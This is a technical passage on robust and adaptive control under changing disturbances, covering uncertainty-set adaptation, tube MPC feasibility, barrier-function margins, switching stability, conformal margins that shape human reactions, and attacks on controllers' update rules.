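A controller can also use a single policy that takes the current uncertainty set as an extra input, instead of switching between policies. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, SIRSA, for unknown physical parameters such as mass and friction. The set has a centre and a width for each parameter. At each step, several neural networks estimate the parameters from the current set and the robot's recent movements. The mean of their estimates becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.

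The policy learns to maximize its average return over the worst fraction α of the parameter values in the set. With α = 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the worst-case return. During training, the method samples parameter values, ranks them by predicted return, and improves the policy on those with the lowest predicted returns. With 20 values and α = 0.25, it uses the five with the lowest predicted returns.

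A simulated robot arm inserting a peg shows why it helps to combine the two parts. The nearer of two boxes accepts only small pegs, while the farther one accepts all sizes. The robot can tell from a few movements how strongly its arm responds to commands, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying to insert it. SIRSA can narrow its range for the arm's response while staying robust to the peg's unknown size. A controller that adapted only after a poor reward would first try the wrong box.

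The table compares the worst returns over 50 sampled sets of parameters, averaged over 20 uncertainty sets and 10 training runs. The last column shows average returns for a running robot whose parameters changed every 50 steps.

| Method | Peg, worst case | Running robot, worst case | Running robot, changing parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy for one large set | 43.2 | 2,272 | – |
| Robust policy given the initial set | 70.6 | 3,806 | 4,336 |
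| Estimates the parameters, maximizes average return | 73.7 | 3,774 | 4,277 |
| Averages five policies, no estimation | 45.2 | 3,988 | 4,698 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 4,146 | 4,913 |
| Knows the true parameters | 78.2 | 4,246 | 4,580 |

SIRSA performed best when the parameters changed, even compared with a policy that was given their true values at every moment. The second-best method did not adapt. The parameters always stayed within the set that the controller received at the start, so a fixed set covered every condition, and the test is only weak evidence that SIRSA can follow drift.

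In a separate test, Xie and colleagues placed the true parameters outside the initial set, beyond its edge by 25% to 100% of its width. The methods that estimated the parameters lost performance more slowly than those that did not. But the width of SIRSA's set reflects only how much its networks' estimates differ. If the networks all make the same error in an unfamiliar situation, the set becomes narrow and excludes the true parameters.

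### One policy for a range of magnitudes

Schott and colleagues avoid having to choose among policies at run time by training one policy against attacks of many sizes. Their adversary chooses the direction and size of each attack separately. To choose the size, it uses a learned function that estimates the return still achievable after an attack of a given size, and finds a size that preserves the required fraction α of the return gap.

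When the attack is as strong as this rule allows, the best achievable value of an action is

α · (value without an attack) + (1 − α) · (worst-case value).

In the earlier example, going straight was worth 0.9 normally and −0.25 in the worst case, while swerving was worth 0.6 and 0.5. With α = 0.3, going straight is worth about 0.10 and swerving 0.53, so the agent learns to swerve. Above α = 0.71, it learns to go straight. The designer now chooses α instead of assuming a magnitude, but still has to do so before deployment.

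If the largest permitted attack is so strong that every action has the same worst-case value, the second term no longer affects the choice, and the agent keeps its normal preferences. It can still learn to recover from misleading measurements, but it has no incentive to choose a safer route. For intermediate values of α, Schott and colleagues report robustness across a wide range of attack sizes without a loss of normal performance. Such a policy needs no trial episodes during operation, but it cannot adjust if the current perturbation turns out to be small.

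### Deciding how far to trust a forecast

A controller can also blend two policies instead of choosing one. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a linear system with known matrices A and B, a quadratic cost on states and inputs, and a forecast ŵ(t) of every future disturbance. The forecast might come from a neural network, with no indication of its accuracy. A controller that trusts the forecast completely achieves the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, but its cost can be arbitrarily far from the optimum if the forecast is wrong. A controller that ignores the forecast limits the damage but wastes good forecasts.

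The first algorithm follows the forecast until the accumulated error passes a threshold, then permanently stops using it. With a small enough threshold, this gives the best guarantees for both perfect and very bad forecasts. But it also drops a slightly inaccurate forecast almost immediately, even if that forecast would have been useful.

Their main method, λ-confident control, applies a fraction λ of the correction that the forecast calls for, with λ between 0 and 1. In the water tank, ignoring its limits and the cost of pumping, the controller would use

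u(t) = −x(t) − λŵ(t), so x(t+1) = w(t) − λŵ(t).

The value of λ that would have minimized the sum of squared levels so far is

λ = (sum of w(i)ŵ(i)) / (sum of ŵ(i)²).

If the forecast inflows were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the actual ones 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, λ is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. The self-tuning version recalculates λ at every step, using a matrix form of this formula that accounts for how each disturbance affects later states. Because the controller has a model of the system and measures each disturbance after it occurs, it can calculate how any λ would have performed, whereas EXP3 has to run bad settings to learn about them.

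Li and colleagues compare the controller's cost with OPT, the cost of a controller that knows every disturbance in advance. For a fixed λ, the ratio of the two is at most

1 + 2h · [ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C ],

where ε measures the accumulated forecast error, and h and C are constants of the system. The best choice is λ = OPT/(OPT + Cε), which gives a limit of

1 + 2hε/(OPT + Cε).

With a perfect forecast, the ratio is 1. As the forecast gets worse, the limit rises towards 1 + 2h/C, the same limit as for ignoring the forecast. If λ were fixed at 1, the limit in the first formula would grow in proportion to ε.

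The best λ is not known in advance, so the self-tuning controller's bound has an extra term proportional to V²/OPT, where V measures variation in the disturbances and the forecasts. V sums, over all time gaps, the largest difference between two values that far apart, so it is small only if both sequences hardly change during the run. If a disturbance swings regularly, V grows in proportion to T. OPT usually grows at the same rate, so V²/OPT also grows in proportion to T, which makes the bound useless for long runs.

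The method worked better in simulation than this would suggest. In one test, a robot followed a looping path that repeated every 60 steps, which is this kind of regular swing. For each level of forecast error, the self-tuning controller's cost was close to that of the best fixed λ, both in this test and in a simulated charging station for electric vehicles. The controller also performed well on a nonlinear cartpole, although its calculations assumed a linear model.

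Like EXP3, the tuning rule gives old data as much weight as new data. In the tank example, suppose the forecast is perfect for 1,000 steps and then becomes unrelated to the real inflow, while its typical size stays the same. After another 1,000 steps, λ has fallen only to about 0.5, so the controller still applies half of the correction even though the forecast is now useless. A low total cost, like low regret, does not limit the state at any particular step.

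## Keeping the controller safe while its assumptions change

All the methods described so far change the controller's assumptions in response to something that has already happened. Even a correct new assumption can come too late, because under the old one the controller may have moved the system into a state from which it cannot recover.

### A correct update that comes too late

The water tank stays at its level when the pump stops and nothing disturbs it. Other systems move away from their target by themselves, such as

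x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ b.

From a positive state x, the strongest correction followed by the worst disturbance leads to 1.2x − 1 + b. This is no further from zero than x only if x is at most 5(1 − b). The states that the controller can hold against every disturbance are therefore

|x| ≤ 5(1 − b).

If b is above 5/6, there are none, because a single disturbance can carry the state from zero past this limit. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the maximal robust safe set as all the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whichever disturbances from the assumed set occur.

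With b = 0.2, the limit is 4.0. A controller designed to operate as far out as possible aims for 3.8, so that a disturbance of 0.2 takes the state exactly to the limit. If b then rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 2.5. Even if the controller learns the new value at once and pushes back with full force, the worst disturbances still take the state from 3.8 to 4.06, 4.37, 4.75 and 5.20. Beyond 5, the controller cannot bring the state back even if the disturbance disappears.

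At full force, the controller takes 5 steps to move the system from 3.8 to below 2.5 if nothing disturbs it, and 12 steps against the worst disturbances of size 0.2. It therefore needed a warning before the first large disturbance. An estimator that works from residuals can't provide one, because the first large residual arrives with that disturbance.

Knowing the most that b can rise per step, r, would help. If b rises by r, the limit moves inwards by 5r, while full force moves the state inwards by at least a fifth of its distance from the limit. The controller can therefore keep up as long as the state is at least 25r inside the limit. With r = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the state must stay below 3.75. If the controller's estimate of b is ten steps old, the limit may have moved inwards by another 0.5, so the state must stay below 3.25.

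### Why shrinking sets preserve a plan

Recursive feasibility depends on whether the uncertainty set shrinks or grows. In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2019) consider a linear system with a known disturbance set W and matrices that depend on an unknown constant parameter θ. The controller uses set-membership estimation, so each set of possible values of θ lies inside the previous one. It plans a tube, a sequence of sets that contains every state the system could reach under any remaining θ and any disturbance in W.

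If a plan exists at one step, the controller can build a plan for the next step from the rest of it. The new state lies in the tube's first predicted set, because the true θ was among the values considered. The remaining inputs satisfy the constraints for every θ in the old set, which includes every θ in the smaller new set. For the final step, a fixed feedback gain keeps the state inside the tube's last set for every remaining θ.

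Drift breaks this argument in one of two ways. If the controller keeps its old set, the true parameter may leave it, and the new state may then lie outside the tube. If the controller enlarges the set to include the new value, it has not checked its old plan against the added values. The same problem arises when it enlarges W.

Even if the set of possible θ only shrinks, the controller can be left without a plan when adaptation changes more than that set. Lu and colleagues fix the feedback gain and the directions of the tube's sides before deployment, so the gain has to stabilize the system for every θ in the initial set. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, point out that such a gain may not exist. Whenever its model improves, their controller recalculates the gain, the tube's shape and the set in which the plan must end. The old plan may not end in the new set, so the update can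 leave the controller without a plan, in which case a robust controller that does not adapt takes over. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) also recalculates the tube online, but its proof of recursive feasibility assumes that this recalculation always has a solution.

Cherenson and Panagou likewise assume recursive feasibility for whatever sequence of margins their conformal method produces. They suggest verifying this assumption using a region of feasible states that depends on the margin. The range 5(1 − b) is such a region, and it can shrink enough to exclude the state at 3.8 when the margin grows.

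### Planning for growth in advance

A controller can handle parameter drift if its plan already allows for it. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, assume that the parameters change by at most a known amount per step and never leave a known set. The bounds that old measurements place on the current parameters then loosen at a known rate. If a parameter can change by 0.01 per step, a measurement that fixes it to within 0.05 now fixes it only to within 0.15 ten steps later.

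The controller applies the same widening to its predictions, so the set it uses for a moment ten steps ahead includes every change that could occur before then. A new measurement can only remove values from the set predicted for a given future moment, so the old plan remains valid even though the set of current parameters may grow from one step to the next. At the end of the horizon, the plan must satisfy the constraints for all of Ω. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) uses the same combination of nested predictions and a final set that is safe for the whole outer set.

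Tanaskovic and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the controller more conservative and suggest using a longer horizon to move the strictest condition further into the future. They also assume that the system is stable without control, which rules out the example above.

A simulation tested the proposed controller on three connected water tanks while two valves changed, one between the first and second tanks and one at the outlet of the third. The level in the first tank had to stay below 12 centimetres, and the levels had to decrease from the first tank to the third. The proposed controller kept within all the limits. A similar controller that estimated the parameters by least squares, giving older data less weight, was less cautious and violated them.

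If the parameters jump further than the assumed rate allows, the set of possible values may become empty. Tanaskovic and colleagues propose treating this as a sign of an abrupt change and restarting from Ω. The restart makes the model set valid again, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the controller can find a plan. The old plan was safe for all of Ω only at its end, and the controller now needs one that is safe for all of Ω from the first step.

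*Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems* (2024) gives a similar condition on a budget for disturbance energy, the sum of the squared disturbances still to come. If the forecast budget falls at every step by at least the energy just used, the planning problem continues to have a solution. If the forecast was too low, the controller has to raise the budget and the guarantee no longer holds. In that case, the paper suggests letting the optimizer also choose a parameter that is normally fixed, which makes a solution more likely but the problem harder to solve.

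### A disturbance set that grows with the data

Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, learn the disturbance set instead of the model. The matrices A and B are known and the controller measures the state exactly, so each residual equals the actual disturbance. The true disturbance set is unknown, but it lies inside a conservative set W that the engineer supplies. W has flat sides, given by V(i)·w ≤ 1 for each side i.

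The learned set is a copy of W that the controller has moved by a vector y and shrunk by a separate factor s(i) for each side. A first linear program finds a small set containing all the disturbances recorded before deployment. It minimizes

s(1) + … + s(n) + ρ

subject to

- V(i)·w ≤ s(i) + V(i)·y for every side i and every recorded disturbance w
- V(i)·y ≤ 1 − ρ for every side i
- 0 ≤ s(i) ≤ ρ ≤ 1 for every side i.

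The last two conditions keep the learned set inside W. In one dimension, if W runs from −1 to 1 and the recorded disturbances range from −0.1 to 0.3, the solution is y = 0.1 with both factors equal to 0.2. The learned set then runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the same interval you would get by keeping a running maximum in each direction.

A second linear program updates the learned set at every step. The new set must contain the previous set and the latest disturbance, so the controller does not have to store every past disturbance. A third linear program finds how far disturbances in the learned set can push the state towards each side of the tube. The planner then chooses its inputs and the size of the tube at each step. The tube is homothetic, meaning that its cross-sections are scaled copies of one shape. That shape is large enough for the outer set W, and the tube returns to full size at the end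 of the horizon, so learning relaxes only the earlier part of the plan.

The statistical guarantee requires independent disturbances from one fixed distribution. If the initial record contains at least

(1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ))

samples, then with confidence 1 − δ a new disturbance falls outside the learned set with probability at most ε. Here e is Euler's number, n_x is the number of state variables and n_v the number of sides of W. The learned set only grows, so the limit ε also holds for every later set.

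So if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee is weak over a long run. In the experiments, ε was 1.74% with 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05. If disturbances fell outside the learned set that often, the chance that none did so in 100 steps would be only 17%. With 10,000 samples, it would be 84%. If the learned set comes to contain the whole true set while a plan exists, the controller is certain to have a plan at every later step.

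Gao and colleagues simulated a vehicle that follows another at a set distance without knowing how the leader will accelerate. For each record size, they ran 100 simulations from a state at the edge of the region where a plan existed.

| Initial samples | Limit on misses per step, ε | Initial relative speed at the edge | Runs with a plan at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.39% | 6.68 | 100% |
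| 1,000 | 1.74% | 6.58 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 6.45 | 100% |

A disturbance outside the learned set leaves the controller without a plan only if the current plan has no margin, which helps explain why the results were so much better than the guarantee. But 100 successful runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. More data made the controller slightly more cautious, since a longer record contains larger disturbances.

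In another comparison, the controller started with only 30 samples and completed the task within its input limits from two states where a conventional controller designed for all of W found no plan. An earlier learning method, which used a tube of fixed size, violated the input limits from one of those states. With 30 samples, the formula allows ε to be as high as 58%, so the guarantee is too weak to explain much of this success. The new method took an average of 0.24 seconds per step, compared with 0.41 for the earlier learning method and 0.03 for the conventional controller.

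The method does not handle drift. If the disturbances grow, the initial record no longer limits the miss rate, and each miss enlarges the set only after the controller has relied on the smaller one. If the disturbances become smaller, the set does not shrink.

### Learning a model over repeated tasks

*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli, 2025) combines model adaptation with iterative learning for a controller that repeats one task from the same starting state. During each run, set-membership estimation shrinks a cube of possible parameter values. The controller also stores the tubes it has planned. It has already found safe inputs for the states in these tubes, so it can use the tubes as the set in which later plans must end. The stored plans also provide an upper estimate of the cost of finishing the task from those states. As the collection grows, a short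 plan becomes enough.

The method needs one complete plan at the start that is safe for every parameter in the initial cube. It also assumes that the parameters are constant and that the engineer knows the set containing every disturbance. Under these assumptions, Petrenz and colleagues prove that the controller always has a plan, satisfies its constraints and keeps its long-run average cost below a fixed limit.

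In the simulation, the controller moved a mass on a spring from position 4 to 0. The spring's stiffness was between 0.5 and 1.5, its damping between 0.1 and 0.3, and the disturbance at most 0.2. The table compares the last of 20 runs with robust adaptive MPC that does not reuse its plans. That version needed a horizon of at least 22 steps to find any plan. A controller that knew the parameters and planned over an unlimited horizon had a cost of 135.

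| Method | Horizon in steps | Cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 25 | 159 | 11.9 s |
| Adaptation and learning | 18 | 139 | 8.0 s |
| Adaptation and learning | 12 | 140 | 3.6 s |
| Adaptation and learning | 8 | 149 | 1.8 s |
| Adaptation and learning | 6 | 161 | 1.3 s |

With a horizon of 12 steps, the learning controller removed about four fifths of the excess cost and took less than a third of the time. If the reported times are for a single plan, they are still far longer than the simulation's 0.1-second step. The disturbance was held constant at 0.1 to make the runs comparable, and the controller never had to estimate its limit. The experiment therefore shows only the benefit of learning a fixed model. If the spring weakened between runs, the true stiffness could fall outside the shrinking cube, and the proof would no longer apply.

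### What a rising safety margin costs

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In every safe state, some available input must also satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant. (The general definition, as in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), allows other increasing functions of h in place of kh.) The system may approach danger, but it must slow down as h gets smaller, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. If the controller always chooses such an input, h never becomes negative.

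To allow for a perturbation, the controller can keep h above a margin m instead of above zero. If m changes over time, the quantity that must stay positive is h − m. Putting it in place of h gives

dh/dt − dm/dt ≥ −k(h − m), or dh/dt ≥ dm/dt − k(h − m).

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall and the robot drives towards it at speed v, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes

v ≤ k(h − m) − dm/dt.

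With k = 1 per second, a distance of 2 metres and a fixed margin of 0.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the margin is growing by 0.2 metres per second, the limit falls to 1.3 metres per second. A robot already at the edge of the margin has to back away at 0.2 metres per second. If the controller leaves out the dm/dt term, the robot can end up as much as 0.2/k, or 0.2 metres, inside the margin while the margin grows.

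Raising the margin m uses some of the same control effort that resists the disturbance. If the robot can reverse at speed U and the disturbance can push it towards the wall at speed D, then at the edge the margin can grow no faster than U − D. The controller usually needs to raise the margin because D has increased, but a larger D also reduces how fast it can do so. If the margin jumps, dm/dt is infinite, and no motor can satisfy this limit.

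*BRACE* (2026) notes that when actuators are limited, a disturbance can leave no input that satisfies the barrier condition in some states. How close the system is to having no such input depends on where it is, so the paper adapts the planned route instead of relying on the controller that follows it. A robot can then avoid a windy passage that no margin would make safe.

### Switching between stable controllers

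Adaptation can also cause instability by changing the feedback. Suppose two controllers are available for a system with state (x, y). At each step, the first changes (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), and the second changes it to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). If either controller is used alone, the state converges to zero. Starting from (0, 1), the first gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13), (1, 0.06) and so on.

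But each controller lets one component grow before it shrinks. If they alternate, the second controller takes over while x is large and turns it into an even larger y. The state (x, y) goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1), and keeps growing.

A dwell time, the minimum number of steps between switches, allows time for the temporary growth to die away. The table shows the long-run factor by which the state changes over one cycle, in which each controller runs once for the given number of steps.

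| Steps before each switch | Change per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.49 |
| 2 | × 4.12 |
| 3 | × 2.28 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
| 5 | × 0.39 |

With a dwell time of five steps, the state shrinks under any switching pattern. But five steps may be too long to wait before making the controller more cautious, because in the earlier example the state became unrecoverable in four.

The dwell time can apply to only one of the two controllers. If the first controller is the cautious one and always runs for at least six steps, the system is stable even if the bold controller sometimes runs for a single step. The supervisor can then switch to the cautious controller at any time and has to wait only before switching back.

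The designer needs no dwell time if all the controllers reduce the same measure of distance from the target at every step, because no switch can then increase that measure. This is a strong requirement, much like requiring a single gain for all models, which Dey and Bhasin wanted to avoid.

### Raising caution quickly and lowering it slowly

Many adaptive rules similarly raise the assumed magnitude quickly after a large disturbance and lower it slowly in a calm period. The forgetting rule for residuals is one example.

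In the scalar example, a storm with disturbances of 0.5 raises the bound to 0.5 and lowers the limit to 2.5. Suppose the state stays below 5 during the storm and 20 calm steps follow. With λ = 0.99, the bound decays to 0.41, so the controller may let the state reach 2.95. If the storm returns with the state at 2.95, the state is again beyond the limit of 2.5, but the worst disturbances now need 10 steps to carry it past 5, instead of the 4 they needed from 3.8. The slow decay gives the controller more time and makes it more likely that some of the disturbances will be mild. It does not protect against the first storm, or against one that comes after a long calm.

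Limiting how fast the assumed magnitude m may rise keeps dm/dt within what the actuators can achieve, so the controller always has an admissible input. But if the disturbance grows faster than this limit allows, the controller runs for a while with a margin that is known to be too small.

The feasibility proofs show that lowering the assumed size of the perturbation, however quickly, never invalidates an existing plan, but raising it can. Lowering it is still risky, because the next plan may lead to states where the controller cannot raise it again.

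### Backup controllers and the outer bound

A backup controller removes this danger if the engineer knows an outer bound, a size that the disturbance will never exceed. Before each step, the supervisor checks every state that could follow from the adapted controller's input. If the backup could keep all of them safe against disturbances up to the outer bound, the supervisor applies the input. Otherwise it switches to the backup. DAD-MPC's nested sets also depend on an outer bound.

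For the scalar system, the outer bound determines how far out the state may go.

| Outer bound | Range that the backup can hold | Furthest state the controller may aim for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.35 | 3.25 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The table does not include the current estimate of the disturbance. Even if recent disturbances never exceeded 0.2, the controller still has to aim for 2.0 or less when the outer bound is 0.5. Adaptation can improve the controller's behavior within that range, for instance by saving energy, but it cannot extend the range. A trusted limit on how fast the disturbance can grow would allow a higher value, such as the 3.75 in the earlier calculation, but the engineer must know that limit too.

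The backup therefore needs a bound on the disturbance, even though the controller adapts because that bound is unknown. Lu and colleagues, Dey and Bhasin, and Petrenz and colleagues all start from a known disturbance set, and the set that Gao and colleagues learn always stays within their outer set.

Physics sometimes provides a bound. Tanaskovic and colleagues argue that the way a stable system works limits its possible parameters. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, even a large overestimate of the parameters is acceptable, because the control law does not use the bound, which only keeps the estimates from drifting away. A disturbance bound that sets the size of a tube or a backup region cannot be overestimated so freely. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the scalar system's range from 4 to 3. For wind or a deliberate attack, a bound that is certain to hold may be too large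 for any backup to exist.

Estimating the outer bound from data weakens the guarantee. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes this for a robot arm with a barrier function. The arm is certain to stay safe if the engineer knows how fast the disturbance can change, but if the controller estimates that rate by conformal prediction, the guarantee becomes a probability of at least 1 − α. This weaker guarantee also requires the recent data to be exchangeable, a condition that drift violates. Gaussian noise has no outer bound, and Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, note that recursive feasibility is then hard to establish, especially if the system also changes over time.

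A residual larger than the outer bound proves that the bound was wrong, but by then the state may already be outside the range that the backup can hold. An engineer can instead make the bound a condition of use. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* treats the disturbance set as part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. For example, grounding a drone fleet whenever forecast winds exceed a set speed makes the bound more likely to hold, although a sudden gust can still exceed it.

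## When the perturbation responds to the controller

People walk and drive differently around a robot that gives them less room, whereas the wind does not change when a drone becomes less cautious. An attacker may also design the perturbation around the controller's update rule. With both people and attackers, changing the assumed magnitude also changes the perturbation, so the controller can misjudge the next perturbation even if its past measurements were accurate.

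### Errors recorded under the old policy

Suppose a delivery robot adds a margin to each pedestrian's predicted position and adjusts it using past prediction errors. The following loop can then occur without anyone being hostile:

1. The robot keeps a wide margin. Pedestrians mostly ignore it, so the prediction errors are small.
2. The controller calculates a narrower margin from these errors.
3. The robot now passes closer, and pedestrians stop or step aside.
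4. The predictions leave out this reaction, so the errors grow and the new margin is too small.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the reaction before the robot changes its plan. The robot repeats its task many times with a fixed margin r, and the recorded errors give q, the margin that this plan needed. The next margin r′ must satisfy

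r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ is the most that the errors can grow per metre of change in the margin. It is the product of two bounds, one on how much the robot's plan changes with the margin and one on how much other people's paths change with the plan. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger.

The second formula requires κ to be below 1. In the table's invented example, a robot that keeps a margin of r needs a margin of 1 − 0.25r to cover 90% of the errors. The engineer does not know this relationship and assumes κ = 0.5. All values are in metres.

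| Episode | Margin used, no allowance | Margin needed | Margin used, with allowance | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without the allowance, the margin is far too small in the second episode and slightly too small in the fourth. With it, the margin shrinks more slowly but is always large enough.

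ACI would respond to the same misses only after they happened, and would guarantee only a long-run average. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a guarantee for each episode. In their tests, the margin is guaranteed to cover the other agents' whole paths in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence over the random sample of recorded runs. To account for limited data, the method calculates q at a stricter level than 90%. It uses the 94% quantile with 1,000 recorded runs and the third-largest error with 200.

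The proof assumes that the first margin is safe, that people keep reacting in the same way, and that the planner can find a plan for each new margin. It also requires a valid κ, so the engineer must bound how strongly people react. If κ were set to 0.1 in the example, the rule would set the second margin to 0.64 metres, but the robot needed 0.84. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the bounds from data. They prove that the margin settles only if κ is below 1/3.

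In one simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, although the predictor assumed that he ignored the car. With the allowance, the margin settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. A rule that used only the latest q covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early episodes, then recovered. Two rules that measured the errors only once used a margin of about 0.54 and also covered almost none of the paths. The pedestrian's random movement was small, so most of the error came from his reaction to the car, which helps explain why a margin that was only moderately too small failed nearly every time.

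In the second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others, starting with a margin of 8 metres. The first errors implied a margin of 1.31 metres, but with κ = 0.6 the rule reduced it only to 3.82 metres. After a few more episodes the margin was about 1 metre, and the reward had risen from 1.6 to 2.68. The convergence proof does not cover a κ this large, so it does not explain why the margin settled. There were no collisions under any rule, even those without an allowance, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

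### When a margin increases the error it guards against

The same loop can occur without other people, because a controller's model may be accurate for some inputs and poor for others. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the state x must not fall below zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the input has the opposite effect to the one predicted.

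The data come from a policy that always applies u = −0.3, which moves x away from zero and keeps every run safe. In 90% of these two-second runs, the model error never exceeds 1.34. A barrier controller with this margin then applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x. According to the model, this should raise x, but it actually lowers x because the input is reversed, and every run becomes unsafe. For any margin r, the input at x = 0 is r and the model error is 2r, so no positive margin covers the error it causes there. A reversed input is an extreme fault, but a larger margin can also do harm in milder cases by making the controller use stronger inputs for which it has no data.

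The paper applies the update rule for r to barrier functions and to Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from a target and must keep shrinking. Here κ limits how much the model error can grow when the margin changes. The first margin no longer has to be safe, but one of the two factors in κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the calculated value may be far too conservative for long tasks.

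In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the researchers used κ = 0.3 and a coverage target of 90%. Their margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within two episodes and covered the model error in 99.8% of runs. Recalibrating without an allowance covered 87.2%, and calibrating only once covered 66.8%. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so the better coverage did not make the robot safer in this test. With an inverted pendulum, calibrating once was enough, but a controller with no margin failed to stabilize the pendulum.

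### Reweighting data from a safe policy

Both of these methods need a bound on the reaction. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid it by using records of what happened after each action. The controller starts with a safe policy and a new policy that earns more but may be unsafe. It gives each action a probability proportional to

min( probability under the new policy, β × probability under the safe policy ).

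A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy. The method raises β from its smallest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the permitted level.

Suppose the safe policy passes close to pedestrians 10% of the time and the new one 90% of the time. With β = 1, the combined policy passes close half the time. Of 100 recorded passes under the safe policy, 10 were close, and in 2 of those a pedestrian had to jump aside. To estimate the risk at β = 1, the method counts each close pass 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each wide one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times, which gives 10%. The method then adds an imaginary pass with the worst outcome and the highest weight, which raises the estimate to 14%. If the permitted risk is 10%, the controller must use a smaller β or collect more data.

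Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays within the permitted level plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. The proof requires that the safe policy's true risk be within the permitted level and that the safe policy sometimes take every action the new policy might take. If the safe policy passed close only once in a thousand times, each of those records would count 500 times at a half-and-half mixture, and a single accident could decide the result.

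The records include a pedestrian's immediate reaction to a close pass. But once people in the neighbourhood learn that the robot no longer gives way, the same action has different consequences, which the records do not cover. A new policy can also lead a robot into situations that the safe one rarely reached. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the controller may have to recalibrate if the situations it encounters start to change. Their experiments did not include a feedback controller. In one, a language model designed sequences resembling biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80% of its designs became infeasible, whereas a moderate limit kept this share down and slightly improved the best design.

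### An attacker who knows the update rule

An attacker can produce a long calm like the one that preceded 45 misses in a row in the earlier ACI example, then strike when the margin is small. An attacker can also do the opposite and make the controller too cautious to be useful. If the assumed magnitude is the running maximum, a single false measurement can keep it too high permanently. With the forgetting rule and λ = 0.99, one false measurement every 69 steps keeps it above half its peak. In the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), an apparent disturbance of 0.9 leaves no state that the controller can hold, so it must stop or switch to a backup even though nothing has pushed the system. Raising caution quickly and lowering it slowly helps when storms return, but it also lets an attacker keep the controller overcautious with only occasional false measurements.

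A conformal threshold is harder to inflate with rare spikes. With a target miss rate of 10%, large errors on fewer than 10% of steps can all count as permitted misses. If the attacker causes them on more than 10% of steps, the threshold must eventually grow to cover some of them, however large they are. With a stricter target of 1%, the attacker only needs to cause large errors on just over 1% of steps.

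Setting a minimum for the assumed magnitude limits what an attacker can gain by waiting. In ACI, the engineer can cap α(t), which keeps the controller from using a very low quantile. With a cap of 0.15 in the storm example, the burst lasts 14 misses instead of 45. The upper limit on the long-run miss rate still holds, because the cap only removes updates that would have made the set smaller. But the threshold still comes from errors recorded during the calm period, so the attack's first perturbation still exceeds it. A minimum set in metres can prevent that first miss too, if it is at least as large as the attack.

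The drawback of a floor is that the controller has to stay at least that cautious even if no attack ever comes. The engineer has to base the floor on what an attacker could do, since measurements from a calm period contain no evidence of that. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow for a minimum margin in their 2025 method, but for technical reasons rather than as a defence. A ceiling set at a trusted outer bound limits how much caution an attacker can provoke.

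### Small residuals around a false state

An attacker who controls the measurements can also keep the residuals small. If the attacker adds a(t) to each measurement, the residual changes by

a(t+1) − Aa(t).

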